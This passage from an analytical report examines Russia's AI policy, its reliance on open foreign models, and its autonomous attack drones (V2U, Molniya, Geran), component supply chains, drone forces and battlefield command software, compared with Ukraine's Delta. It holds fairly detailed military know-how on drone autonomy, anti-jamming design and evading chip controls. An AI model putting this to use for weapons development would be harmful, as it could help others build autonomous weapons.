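Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, objects that the law leaves too much to the government, ignores security and gives citizens almost no protection. She expects it to entrench Sber and Yandex and make Russia's lag permanent. Kuteynikov and Popovets also see the law as a bargain that does more to control developers than to manage the risks of AI. Its effects will depend largely on decrees that the government has yet to issue.

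### Weak institutions or a workable shortcut

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's weakness on insecure property rights and a lack of independent courts and political competition. Nebius, a company that Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no firm based in Russia could win such a contract, even without sanctions, because customers would fear for their data. In Iran, he adds, a technology boom in the 2010s ended when members of the elite seized the successful companies.

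Kiselev goes too far when he says that regimes run by a small circle are destined for technological stagnation. China is a counterexample, and Russia's best models depend on Chinese work. He is more convincing on why people and investors stay away. Yandex and T-Bank both changed hands under political pressure, and Russia's research spending has barely grown as a share of the economy since 2010, a period that began long before the chip embargo. Better courts would not by themselves bring back Nvidia's chips, though the sanctions are a response to a war that the same political system started.

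Tigran Khudaverdyan, a member of Yandex's management board, is less interested in catching up. He wants Russia to develop its own models but use open ones wherever they are better. In The Moscow Times' *В «Яндексе» спрогнозировали катастрофическое отставание России в искусственном интеллекте* (2026), he warns that Russia could fall catastrophically behind if it gives up open models. Yandex has a commercial interest in this view, since its models start from Qwen. Putin has moved in a similar direction. He once said that a monopoly in AI would make its owner ruler of the world, but now says that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026).

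Khudaverdyan is probably right for many of the state's purposes. A ministry can use an adapted Qwen to summarise documents and keep its questions on Russian servers. The armed forces can use open-weight models too, just as they fly drones with foreign parts. But running the models still takes chips. T-Bank's public demonstration served about 20 people at once from a single H100, so serving 10,000 officials at once would take around 500 H100s.

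The shortcut also depends on Alibaba, which could stop publishing the weights of its new models. It does little for the rest of the economy if companies do not use the resulting models. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in 2025 that most Russian industries were "millions of light years away from AI".

### Selling sovereignty abroad

Sber nonetheless hopes to sell its models to governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want a national AI system but cannot afford to develop one. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, admits that such a system would at first be slower and less clever than Anthropic's or DeepSeek's, but argues that it would be cheaper and would fit the buyer's values. Promoting Russian models abroad is one of the new law's aims.

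The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* points out that what a buyer would get from Russia is not settled. A government that receives the weights could keep running the model if Moscow cut it off. One that only rents access to a service in Russia would expose its data to Russian law and could lose the service, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June.

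Sber publishes the weights of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, so a government with enough chips can try it without a contract. It can also download Qwen and adapt it, as T-Bank did. Beyond the weights, Sber can offer engineers and local training data, and it is willing to build in whatever political filters the customer wants. Some governments may well pay for that, but there is little sign of wider demand. The main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 1,308 downloads in a month.

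## Russia's autonomous drones

The chip shortage that slows Russia's language models matters much less for its drones, because a computer that costs a few hundred dollars can recognise a lorry from the air. Russia has put such computers into several kinds of attack drone, and in the most advanced ones a human may no longer make the final choice of target. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

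### From remote control to independent targeting

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. Defenders usually put jammers near what they want to protect, so the link tends to fail just before the drone arrives. Other jammers block satellite navigation signals.

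One remedy for jamming is a fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels as it flies. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but its weight shortens the drone's range and reduces the explosives it can carry, and every drone still needs its own pilot. The other remedy is to automate more of the drone's operation.

Engineers first automated terminal guidance, the steering at the end of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. The software needs no information about what the patch contains, but the link must work until the pilot has marked the target. Ukrainian troops captured one Russian drone of this kind in the Kherson region after jamming brought it down before it had locked on, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*.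 In June 2025, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

A drone with no link at all has to navigate by itself, for example by comparing the ground below with stored aerial pictures. It also has to pick a target by matching its camera images against categories from its training. If it then attacks without further human action, it is an autonomous weapon, although people still decide where to send it and which categories to include.

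### The V2U

The Russian drone that comes closest to autonomy is the V2U, a small propeller plane that carries a warhead of about 3 kilograms and launches from a catapult. It cruises at 60 km/h for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects captured drones, estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

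Ukraine's military intelligence service published its findings on the early version in June 2025. The drone carried a good camera, a laser sensor pointing at the ground, a 128-gigabyte drive that could hold aerial pictures, and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer designed for robots. It had only one GPS receiver, which the service took as a sign that the Russians had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming (Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*). It also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a Russian operator could fly it over Ukraine's mobile network.

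Bondar reports that the V2U drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried a modem, while those from October and November had no means of outside communication. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports that Beskrestnov had seen at least three of the newer kind. He warned that such a drone could fly alone along a road or railway looking for a target, and that jammers would have nothing to suppress.

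The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free object-recognition program from 2020 that draws boxes around the objects in each video frame. Bondar writes that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by what they are. This is a little puzzling, because YOLOv5 normally sorts objects into categories such as "car" and "person".

The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. According to Beskrestnov, seven drones formed a circle in the air and then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. He thought the drones had detected the crowd on their own and used coloured markings on their wings to identify one another. Bondar accepts most of this account, including the claim that the drones departed from a planned mission, but calls the explanation of the markings an inference that nobody can confirm.

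This attack is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks, because V2Us from the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have seen the market on a screen and ordered the attack. Only the Russians know what the planned mission was. The lack of a modem in other drones is much better evidence that nobody steered them, but public descriptions of those drones cover their parts more thoroughly than their behaviour in combat.

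If the software did choose the market, Long War Journal suggests it may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that a drone can learn to recognise a howitzer fairly easily, because few other things look like one. A soldier's private car is harder to identify because it looks like any other car until someone in uniform gets into it.

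The software may improve as its developers collect more footage. *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (Hubina, 2025) describes a reconnaissance version of the V2U that lands by parachute. This version could bring back such footage.

### What wreckage can prove

A drone without a receiver cannot take orders in flight, so examiners who find none can rule out a remote pilot, unless the crash destroyed the antenna. Finding no receiver in several fairly intact drones is strong evidence that nobody was steering them. But a drone without a pilot does not necessarily choose its own target. It could fly to fixed coordinates, as older cruise missiles do, and use its computer only to navigate. Bondar therefore says that AI hardware alone does not confirm autonomy.

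Software and stored data are better evidence because they can show which objects the drone was able to recognise, but they may not show whether that function was switched on during a particular attack. Almost all the technical evidence comes from Ukrainian military intelligence and from Beskrestnov, who works closely with the Ukrainian armed forces. They have the wreckage and the expertise, but Ukraine has an interest in alarming the countries whose companies make the parts. "Likely" therefore seems about right for the V2U.

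The evidence is stronger for an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a different drone, a Molniya, killed three civilians near a petrol station. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings. The Molniya flew in a group of about six drones, which had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian experts said the Jetson computer was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of target it could recognise.

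The Russians had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to choose a target there, probably propane tanks. It failed to get around a building and exploded nearby before reaching its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Bondar called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from an autonomous Russian drone. Her April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include people who were only wounded.

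The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article shows no wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. The software's choice was also narrow, since people had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. A simpler drone aimed at the same place might have killed just as many.

### Kronshtadt, ZALA and Molniya

Bondar compares several Russian drone makers and finds that the most ambitious one did worst. Kronshtadt, a private company that depends on state contracts, makes a large reconnaissance and strike drone called Orion. In 2021 it also presented Grom, a planned uncrewed combat aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones, which would divide tasks among themselves and replace any that were lost. Two years later Kronshtadt turned to another company for swarm-control software, and in 2024 it could show only a new design for Grom's body. Ukrainian soldiers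 told CSIS they had seen no sign of such swarms in combat. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down Orions, and examiners found none of the advanced onboard computing that AI usually needs. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

ZALA Aero, part of the Kalashnikov arms group, sells to civilian customers as well as the army. Its IRRA software analyses video aboard drones that inspect pipelines and look for wildfires. ZALA also makes the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle over an area before diving into a target). A Lancet operator told Russian television about a function called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" during the final approach. Bondar infers that the Lancet uses IRRA. This is plausible, since energy customers would give ZALA money and a lot of practice, but a similar name is weak evidence.

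The Lancet seems to be less autonomous than the V2U. A reconnaissance drone finds the target, people on the ground select it, and the Lancet carries out the attack. ZALA advertised a strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone to show what the Lancet could do, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a human had been steering it.

The Molniya drone began in the garages of civilian engineers and volunteers who wanted to help the Russian army. Its frame is mostly foam and plywood, and the first version reportedly cost about $300. Reports of it at the front appeared in May 2024. After it proved useful, the state paid for mass production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it. Molniya-1 flew 30–40 kilometres, and the twin-engined Molniya-2 can reach 80. All mass-produced versions have simple terminal guidance, which follows a high-contrast moving object without identifying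 it. Russia later added the Jetson computers that Ukraine found in Zaporizhzhia, and tested them there between May and July 2026, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026).

In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. At around $50,000 each, the Lancets would have cost about $20 million. The Molniyas would have cost about $11 million even if they had all been the $5,000 version with better optics and a satellite link. The launch figures do not show how often either drone hit its target.

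Bondar concludes that simple AI in large numbers of cheap drones has been more valuable than sophisticated designs. The three cases support this, though the V2U is a partial exception because Russia used dozens a day even though it has the most ambitious software of these drones.

### The Geran series

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Shahed-136, a long-range Iranian attack drone. Iran supplied the first ones in 2022 and helped Russia build its own. The basic model flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it can hit a power station but not a moving train. In June 2025, Ukrainian specialists found a variant with a camera, a video link and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. Militarnyi reports that the computer compared camera images with stored models of objects, either to guide the last part of the flight or to select a target.

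The newest finds date from August 2026. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reports that Russia has begun fitting Geran-2s with passive radar seekers. These sensors detect the radio waves from an air-defence radar and steer the drone towards it. Missiles have used this method for decades, and it needs neither an operator nor image recognition. On a mass-produced drone it could be a serious problem for Ukraine, because a crew that switches off its radar to avoid one Geran can't see the others.

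The same release lists a Chinese camera from the Geran-4, a newer model with a jet engine. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that the Geran-4 detects and strikes targets on its own. The camera is equally consistent with that claim and with remote piloting. Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in the new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile and said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI.

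Technology now seems to be flowing back to Iran. Bondar cites reports from 2026 that Iran has used Russian-made Geran-2s against the United Arab Emirates.

### Where the components come from

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts from captured Russian weapons, with more than 5,350 entries in January 2026. Bondar selected the 705 drone parts that could support AI (465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors) and sorted them by the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters.

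| Headquarters | Processors | Memory | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57% | 69% | 38% |
| Switzerland | 23% | not given | not given |
| Netherlands | 8% | not given | 14% |
| China | not given | not given | 16% |
| Japan | not given | not given | 15% |

Weighted by the number of parts, the American share is about 56%. China's is under 9%, even though reports often describe China as Russia's main source of drone parts.

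The two accounts are compatible because the location of a company's headquarters doesn't show where a part was made or who sold it to Russia. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. The study also leaves out motors, batteries and airframes. Militarnyi reports that most of the V2U's parts came from Chinese factories, including the motor, the batteries and the board that holds the American computer.

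The count also gives a cheap microcontroller the same weight as a Jetson, and it includes every processor that could in theory run AI, whether or not it did. Captured drones are not a random sample of those Russia builds. The figures are good evidence that Russia's drones depend on American designs, but they don't show how much worse the drones would perform with Chinese ones.

Stopping the supply would be hard. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in the Zaporizhzhia drones were its own. It said it does not sell them in Russia but cannot track each one through resellers. The module in the Monokhrom missile dates from March 2025, three years after the United States restricted chip sales to Russia.

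The quantities are also small. If each of the 2,200 Molniya-2s launched in September 2025 had carried a Jetson, a year of launches at that rate would have used about 26,000 of them. At $500 each, they would cost $13 million, less than 1% of what Russian companies budget for AI hardware. Smugglers can carry such modules in a suitcase, unlike data-centre servers. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) attributes Russia's progress to its heavy investment in narrow military uses of AI. Free software and cheap American computers probably matter at least as much, and other countries and armed groups could use them to do something similar.

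### Rubikon and the Unmanned Systems Forces

At the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022, the Russian army had few small drones and no organised way to train people to use them. Volunteers filled part of the gap. Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded that year, now has training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. Its courses usually last two to three months, while contract soldiers in the regular army may get only three weeks of training of any kind before they fight.

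In August 2024 the defence ministry set up its own version, the Rubikon Centre for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, and moved some of the best volunteer units into it. FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) ranks the centre's creation among the Russian military's most important developments of 2024 and 2025. Rubikon's elite crews go to a part of the front, fight there and teach the local units what has worked. They mainly target Ukraine's drone operations, attacking antennas, satellite terminals and supply routes as well as the drones themselves. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics and better coordination when Rubikon arrived.

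The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces since 2025, are meant to spread these methods further, with Rubikon as their leading formation. In *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects the reform to produce around 190 battalions and to replace the many improvised units with ones that share common training and tactics. The pace will depend on the war. By November 2026 the branch was still expanding its structure, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). Russia also plans a military academy for drone warfare and already teaches schoolchildren to fly drones.

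Horowitz's theory would have predicted that Russia would struggle to adopt drones. Drones are cheap, but using them well requires an army to change how it trains and promotes people, and the Russian army was rigid in 2022. It adapted by letting outsiders experiment and then copying what worked. Bondar's claim that training, not hardware alone, decides battles is too strong as a general rule, because Rubikon also gets more money and better equipment than ordinary units.

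### Effects on the war

FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds that, even with these reforms, Russia achieved no decisive breakthrough in 2025, though it narrowed Ukraine's lead in drone use. By autumn Russia's Centre group of forces had around 1,700 drone crews, the densest concentration on the front, and several Rubikon detachments, but it still failed to break through. According to FPRI, Ukraine usually innovates first, and Russia then copies the idea and often scales it up more effectively.

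Autonomous drones played little part in any of this. The Centre group limited itself to 4,000 FPV drones a day at the end of the summer, while Beskrestnov's estimate for the V2U in May was 30 to 50 a day on several parts of the front. One of the group's armies gave the crews who attacked supply routes 560 drones a day, made up of 360 quadcopters, 111 drones on fibre-optic cables and 89 Molniyas. Almost all of these would have needed a pilot at least until the final approach. The year's results are therefore good evidence of what piloted drones can do in large numbers, but offer very little evidence of what autonomous ones could do at the same scale.

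Russia may have moved ahead of Ukraine in drone autonomy in 2026. In September Beskrestnov said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in the use of AI in drones, citing the V2U and the new Molniya, and that Ukraine did not yet use the technology widely. He also said the Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon. RT, a Russian state outlet, had an obvious reason to publicise his remarks, but Beskrestnov is Ukrainian and knows the hardware well. Ukraine is testing its own drones that select targets in occupied Crimea. The Russian autonomous attacks known so far have involved small groups, typically of two to seven drones.

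The area in which drones make any movement dangerous has also grown. At the end of 2024, Ukraine was trying to extend it from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. It now reaches up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact, according to Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*. This makes it harder for either army to gather troops for a breakthrough, which may be one reason better drones have not produced one.

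Ukraine has also targeted Rubikon. In November it said it had hit four Russian drone control posts in one day, including one of Rubikon's, and was still assessing the losses (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). Ukrainian forces also struck a Rubikon base in occupied Berdiansk, about 105 kilometres behind the front. Ukrainian officials reported losses among the instructors there, but *Ukraine Hits the COMMAND Network Behind Russia’s Drone Attacks* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) describes those losses as unverified. If the reports are right, Russia will find the instructors harder to replace than its plywood drones.

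## Russia's battlefield command software

Drones now carry out up to 80% of the Russian army's fire missions, according to Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of the Unmanned Systems Forces. The army therefore needs software that passes information from drones to the people who decide and shoot. For about two decades, Russia tried to build one system for all its command and control, meaning the people, procedures and software through which a military collects information, decides and gives orders. During the war, it has turned to smaller programs, some apparently built by civilian engineers.

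Most of what outsiders know about Russia's battlefield command software comes from Russians. The fullest account, CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, also by Bondar, draws on Russian military journals, more than 150 Telegram channels and groups, and official statements. Journal authors tend to describe how systems ought to work, and some want support for their own projects. The volunteers on Telegram know the tools well but have reasons to praise them, and officials mostly report success. Because these biases all favor the software, admissions of failure deserve more trust than claims of success.

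### The single automated system

Russian military writers call the original plan the automated command and control system for forces and weapons. It would link sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level, so a commander could see a target and order an attack on it through the same network. The Pentagon has a similar concept, Joint All-Domain Command and Control.

Russia's work on battlefield command software began in the early 2000s and dealt mainly with standards for terminology, equipment and data. In 2013 the defence ministry adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, as the common platform for its command systems. This gave the ministry control over the underlying code and made it less dependent on Microsoft, but front-line units still did not get a working system.

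CSIS blames institutions more than technology. The ministry relied on Soviet-era state research institutes, which are good at building missiles and jamming equipment but lack the staff and working methods for modern software. Developers were supposed to find out what users needed before designing anything, and still did this largely with paper questionnaires. The information was often late or incomplete, and it was split among several organisations, with none clearly responsible for the whole.

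The Unified Tactical-Level Control System (UTLCS) was meant to bring digital command to units at the front. The army reportedly used it in a 2016 exercise, and production had started by 2018. Reports from the field described unreliable data links, weak resistance to jamming and inconsistent integration across units. Alexei Leonkov, a military commentator, wrote in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta in August 2026 that UTLCS never became a working tool for the infantry. He thinks it was too complex, partly because it required new equipment across the whole vehicle fleet. The data link and jamming problems were technical, so CSIS may understate how much technology held Russia back.

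The ministry has since tried to fix some of the institutional problems. In the first half of 2026 it appointed deputy heads for digital transformation in its central command bodies, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. It used to leave new software entirely to the defence industry, but now wants to write the most critical programs itself, according to Коммерсантъ's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026).

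### Glaz/Groza

Without waiting for the ministry, many soldiers used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to mark targets and share coordinates, and Discord, a chat service for video gamers, to stream drone footage and coordinate attacks. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware spread among Russian troops and copied their locations, contacts and files. Russia banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted the units that relied on it, though many kept using it through software that hides a user's location.

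Volunteers and civilian engineers began writing Russian replacements, and the army adopted the ones that worked. One is Glaz/Groza ("eye" and "thunderstorm"), whose developer is unknown. Pilot versions reached units in early 2024, and by August 2025 many drone and artillery crews were using it routinely.

Glaz runs on the drone operator's controller, and Groza runs on a laptop or tablet used by the people directing the guns. When the operator marks a target on the video, Glaz works out its position and sends it to Groza, which calculates how to aim. After the first shot the operator marks where the shell landed, and Groza calculates a correction. Crews used to work out positions by hand and report them by voice.

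CSIS says the software has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. It gives no timings from actual strikes, and "hours" probably describes the slowest cases, because artillery observers could correct fire by radio long before drones existed. A large reduction is still plausible. None of the steps the software handles needs AI, since the calculations are mostly geometry and standard firing tables.

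Newer versions also help units plan drone flights and reserve radio frequencies, because Russian units often jam their own side's drones. Soldiers learn to use the software at an artillery academy and at the volunteer-run Archangel school, where the course lasts ten days. The ministry now supports tools that civilians and soldiers develop independently, as long as the tools work with its other systems and meet its security rules, according to *Russia’s Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (Khomyakov, 2026).

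### Svod

In early 2025 Russian military scholars admitted that the army still had no complete system for managing its drones. They put Russia one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which had a system called Delta. Defence minister Andrei Belousov announced a Russian system called Svod that August. CSIS could not tell whether it was a new design or a reworked version of earlier projects. The news site Lenta.ru reports that Russian officials now accept the comparison with Delta.

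The Centre group of forces tested Svod first, and in December 2025 Belousov ordered its introduction in every group of forces by September 2026. Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy minister for digital development, told the business daily Kommersant on 24 November that all six groups had used it in September "to one degree or another", and that the ministry had therefore met the target. His wording could cover anything from a few headquarters to thousands of units. Shcherbinin added that the ministry still had to add users and train more instructors.

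He describes Svod as a set of linked services that show soldiers what is happening around them, including in the air and on the radio spectrum. Neighbouring units can use it to pass targets directly to each other. Ordinary soldiers can use it too. When they report a fault, developers correct it and send everyone an update, whereas the older programme used questionnaires.

Shcherbinin says Svod is not an automated command system. But in July Major General Konstantin Nechaev, who commands the Centre group, told Belousov that Svod had made it possible to automate fire against the enemy and that its users spoke of it only positively, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Nechaev was briefing the minister on the minister's own project, so he had little reason to mention its faults.

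CSIS suggests judging Svod by whether Russian units decide faster and coordinate better. That will be hard to measure because Russia has been expanding its drone forces at the same time. It is also unclear how much AI Svod contains. Leonkov says it stores data for training neural networks, but a commentator in the nationalist newspaper Zavtra pointed out in October that nobody had discussed how deeply it uses AI.

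### Image recognition and paperwork

Russian military specialists rate their own AI on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in operation). They put image and sound processing at 6–9 and text processing at 1–3. A 6 means roughly that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, so the 6–9 range covers both prototypes and equipment in regular use.

The gap exists partly because the army could use image recognition immediately. It helps a drone find and follow a vehicle, and combat quickly shows whether it works. Developers also share a toolkit, Platform-GNS, for training neural networks to recognise objects. Russian defence companies, military organisations and universities get it free, and its version for spotting ground targets from the air can run on Russian processors. Text is harder for developers because a model has to interpret the meaning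 and context of Russian military documents, and the army had no certified tools for secure use.

One analysis of how commanders use their time when planning and carrying out a mission found that they spend more than 55% of it drafting, presenting and approving documents, which leaves less than 45% for decisions and coordination. A language model could shorten the drafting, but approvals will take as long as before unless the army changes its procedures. Under Horowitz's theory, that organisational change should be harder than adopting the model.

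The low rating for text is now somewhat out of date. More than 2,000 people in over 35 central military bodies have access to a system based on a large language model, according to Коммерсантъ's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026). It searches and summarises laws and regulations, and prepares short briefs. The ministry is also connecting it to internal documents so that it can look up a relevant order before answering.

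But this is still office work on documents marked "for official use", a level below state secrets, so the system presumably has no access to secret war plans. Kommersant reports that where existing rules do not yet allow an AI tool, the ministry can run a "military-technical experiment" with a limited group of users on a separate part of its network. This lets it get around slow regulation without dropping security checks.

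The ministry is also introducing AI that combines intelligence from several sources, identifies objects and suggests which targets to attack with which weapons. The suggestions take account of speed, range, accuracy and cost. According to Kommersant, Shcherbinin compared the technology to products from the American companies Palantir and Anduril and said some of it was in combat trials. He did not say how well it performed.

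### Drone footage as training data

In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that Russian drones inflict on Ukraine. The ministry then released a video of him visiting a command post of the Centre group, where staff demonstrated software that collects and analyses drone operators' reports. The system links footage to each pilot's personal number, so instructors can see whether a pilot is improving. It also supplies material for training AI models. The video was probably meant as propaganda, but it shows what the ministry is trying to build.

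Linking footage to a pilot's personal number shows who flew the drone, but two pilots could still claim the same burnt-out vehicle, so CSIS's statement that the link eliminates opportunities to falsify results seems too strong. Mistakes in crediting strikes would also affect AI training, because a model learns from whatever labels people attach to the pictures.

Even an imperfect database could be very valuable, because the general image-recognition models anyone can download will have been trained on few images of camouflaged vehicles filmed through cheap drone cameras in bad weather. Russia gets such images every day, and few countries outside the war can collect anything similar.

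### Foreign models on closed networks

CSIS says that Russian developers adapt foreign open-weight models for military use and run them on their own tightly controlled computers. It names Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and YOLO, the object-recognition program reportedly found in the V2U drone.

The evidence is much better for image recognition than for language models. The body of the study says only that the military will "likely" use the same language models as civilian companies, an inference based largely on Russian job advertisements. More than a third of AI vacancies mention systems that search a collection of documents before answering, and the ministry is now building such a system. Bondar repeats in her April study that Russians adapt Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for military use. Коммерсантъ does not name the model behind the ministry's system. A model with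 a Russian name might still be partly foreign, since several leading Russian civilian models started from Qwen.

If the ministry uses such a model, other governments can do little about it. If the model were Llama, Meta could not shut it off the way Anthropic shut off Claude in June. Meta's licence forbids most military uses, but the company cannot inspect Russian servers and would have little hope of enforcing the licence in a Russian court.

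Chip controls would not help much at this scale either. If 200 of the ministry's 2,000 users sent questions at once, the ministry would need about ten H100s at the rate of T-Bank's demonstration, and smugglers could easily supply those. Controls could still make it expensive to give a model to hundreds of thousands of soldiers or to train a new one from scratch.

Governments and companies have more influence before a model's weights are published, when they can still withhold a model that would give an enemy a large military advantage. But withholding the next model would not remove existing ones, and a model from last year may be good enough to summarise regulations. An American decision would not bind Alibaba or Mistral either. After publication, the main remaining obstacles are a lack of suitable data, of computers to run the model and of an army willing to change how it works, all of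 which Russia is now working on.

### Human authority

In Russian military writing, AI has a supporting role in command. It may process sensor data, forecast losses or the speed of an advance, and propose courses of action, but the commander decides and remains responsible. The target recommendations now in combat trials nominally fit this doctrine. Russian media do not always make this distinction clear. The state news agency RIA Novosti described the same technology as AI "for making decisions in combat", without making clear who decides.

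In practice, an officer who trusts the software may approve its suggestions without checking them. The pressure to do so is more likely to come from moving targets, which can be lost in a delay of a few minutes, than from the number of strikes. According to Ishtuganov, Russian forces hit roughly 300 targets a day. That is an average of 50 for each of the six groups of forces, or about one every half hour, which would not by itself force officers to skip the checks.

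Later versions of the V2U may choose targets with no operator able to intervene, which would be the clearest departure from human control. Even this might be compatible with Russia's official position. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru in October that autonomous functions do not make a weapon "irresponsible", because people and state institutions decide to develop, deploy and use it. On that view, a commander who launches a V2U has already exercised human authority, even if the software later picks the target. Lenta.ru also cites a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States got provisions on human control removed from a draft text on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

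## Battlefield AI in Ukraine and in European defence

Ukraine cannot train a frontier model, but its digital command system, Delta, was working well before Russia began introducing Svod to match it. Delta puts drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one map. Most of Ukraine's other military AI consists of small programs that run on cheap drones and are trained on a very large collection of combat footage.

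### Delta

Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group, developed the Delta system after 2014 while fighting Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. The group's reconnaissance drones could find targets, but the reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the targets had often moved by then. NATO helped pay for Delta's development. The army still kept using paper maps and radios for years, according to Méheut and Konovalova (2026) in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*. That changed in 2022, when Aerorozvidka's co-founder used Delta to find weak points in the Russian columns approaching Kyiv, drawing partly on reports from civilians who had watched tanks pass their houses. By the summer of 2025, Delta was the standard system for the whole military.

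When a Ukrainian officer sees a Russian soldier on drone video, the officer enters the soldier's position and a marker appears on every nearby unit's map. Any team with a drone in range can attack. The marker also records earlier attacks, so a newly arrived unit can see who has already attacked a howitzer and how often. In the US Army, such a report normally goes up to a headquarters, which sends back an order. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* points out that a vehicle can drive into cover while the report is still on its way.

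A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery used to take at least 20 minutes to fire after a unit reported a target, and now takes three to five. This is only one officer's recollection, but it is more specific than the claims about Russia's Glaz/Groza.

Ukrainian units logged 200,218 drone strikes in the Delta combat system in June 2026, up from 105,798 in January, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. These figures include hits on shelters and Russian drones shot down. The number of strikes probably did rise a lot, but some of the increase may reflect better recording, since a new module replaced paper reports early in the year. Units also earn points for confirmed strikes, which gives them a reason to log every one. The ministry separately counts 820,000 reports on the results of attacks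 over the past year. If strikes rose steadily from January to June, those six months alone would total about 918,000, so the two counts must measure different things.

Delta relies on AI less than its reputation suggests. The system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, or about 2.3 million a month. Its automatic target detection processes a little over 100,000 a month, around 4% of the total if the ministry counts streams the same way in both cases. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the software finds 70% of the targets in the video it examines. The ministry does not give a false-alarm rate, and a detector can find nearly all the targets if it also flags many objects that are not targets.

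### Brave1 and the points system

Brave1, a state programme founded in 2023, gives developers grants and access to combat units that will test their products. It also runs an online shop where military units spend points earned from confirmed strikes, so manufacturers soon find out whether soldiers want their products. Foreign companies can also send equipment for trials through the "Test in Ukraine" scheme. According to CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, the innovation cycle at the front takes months, and sometimes weeks.

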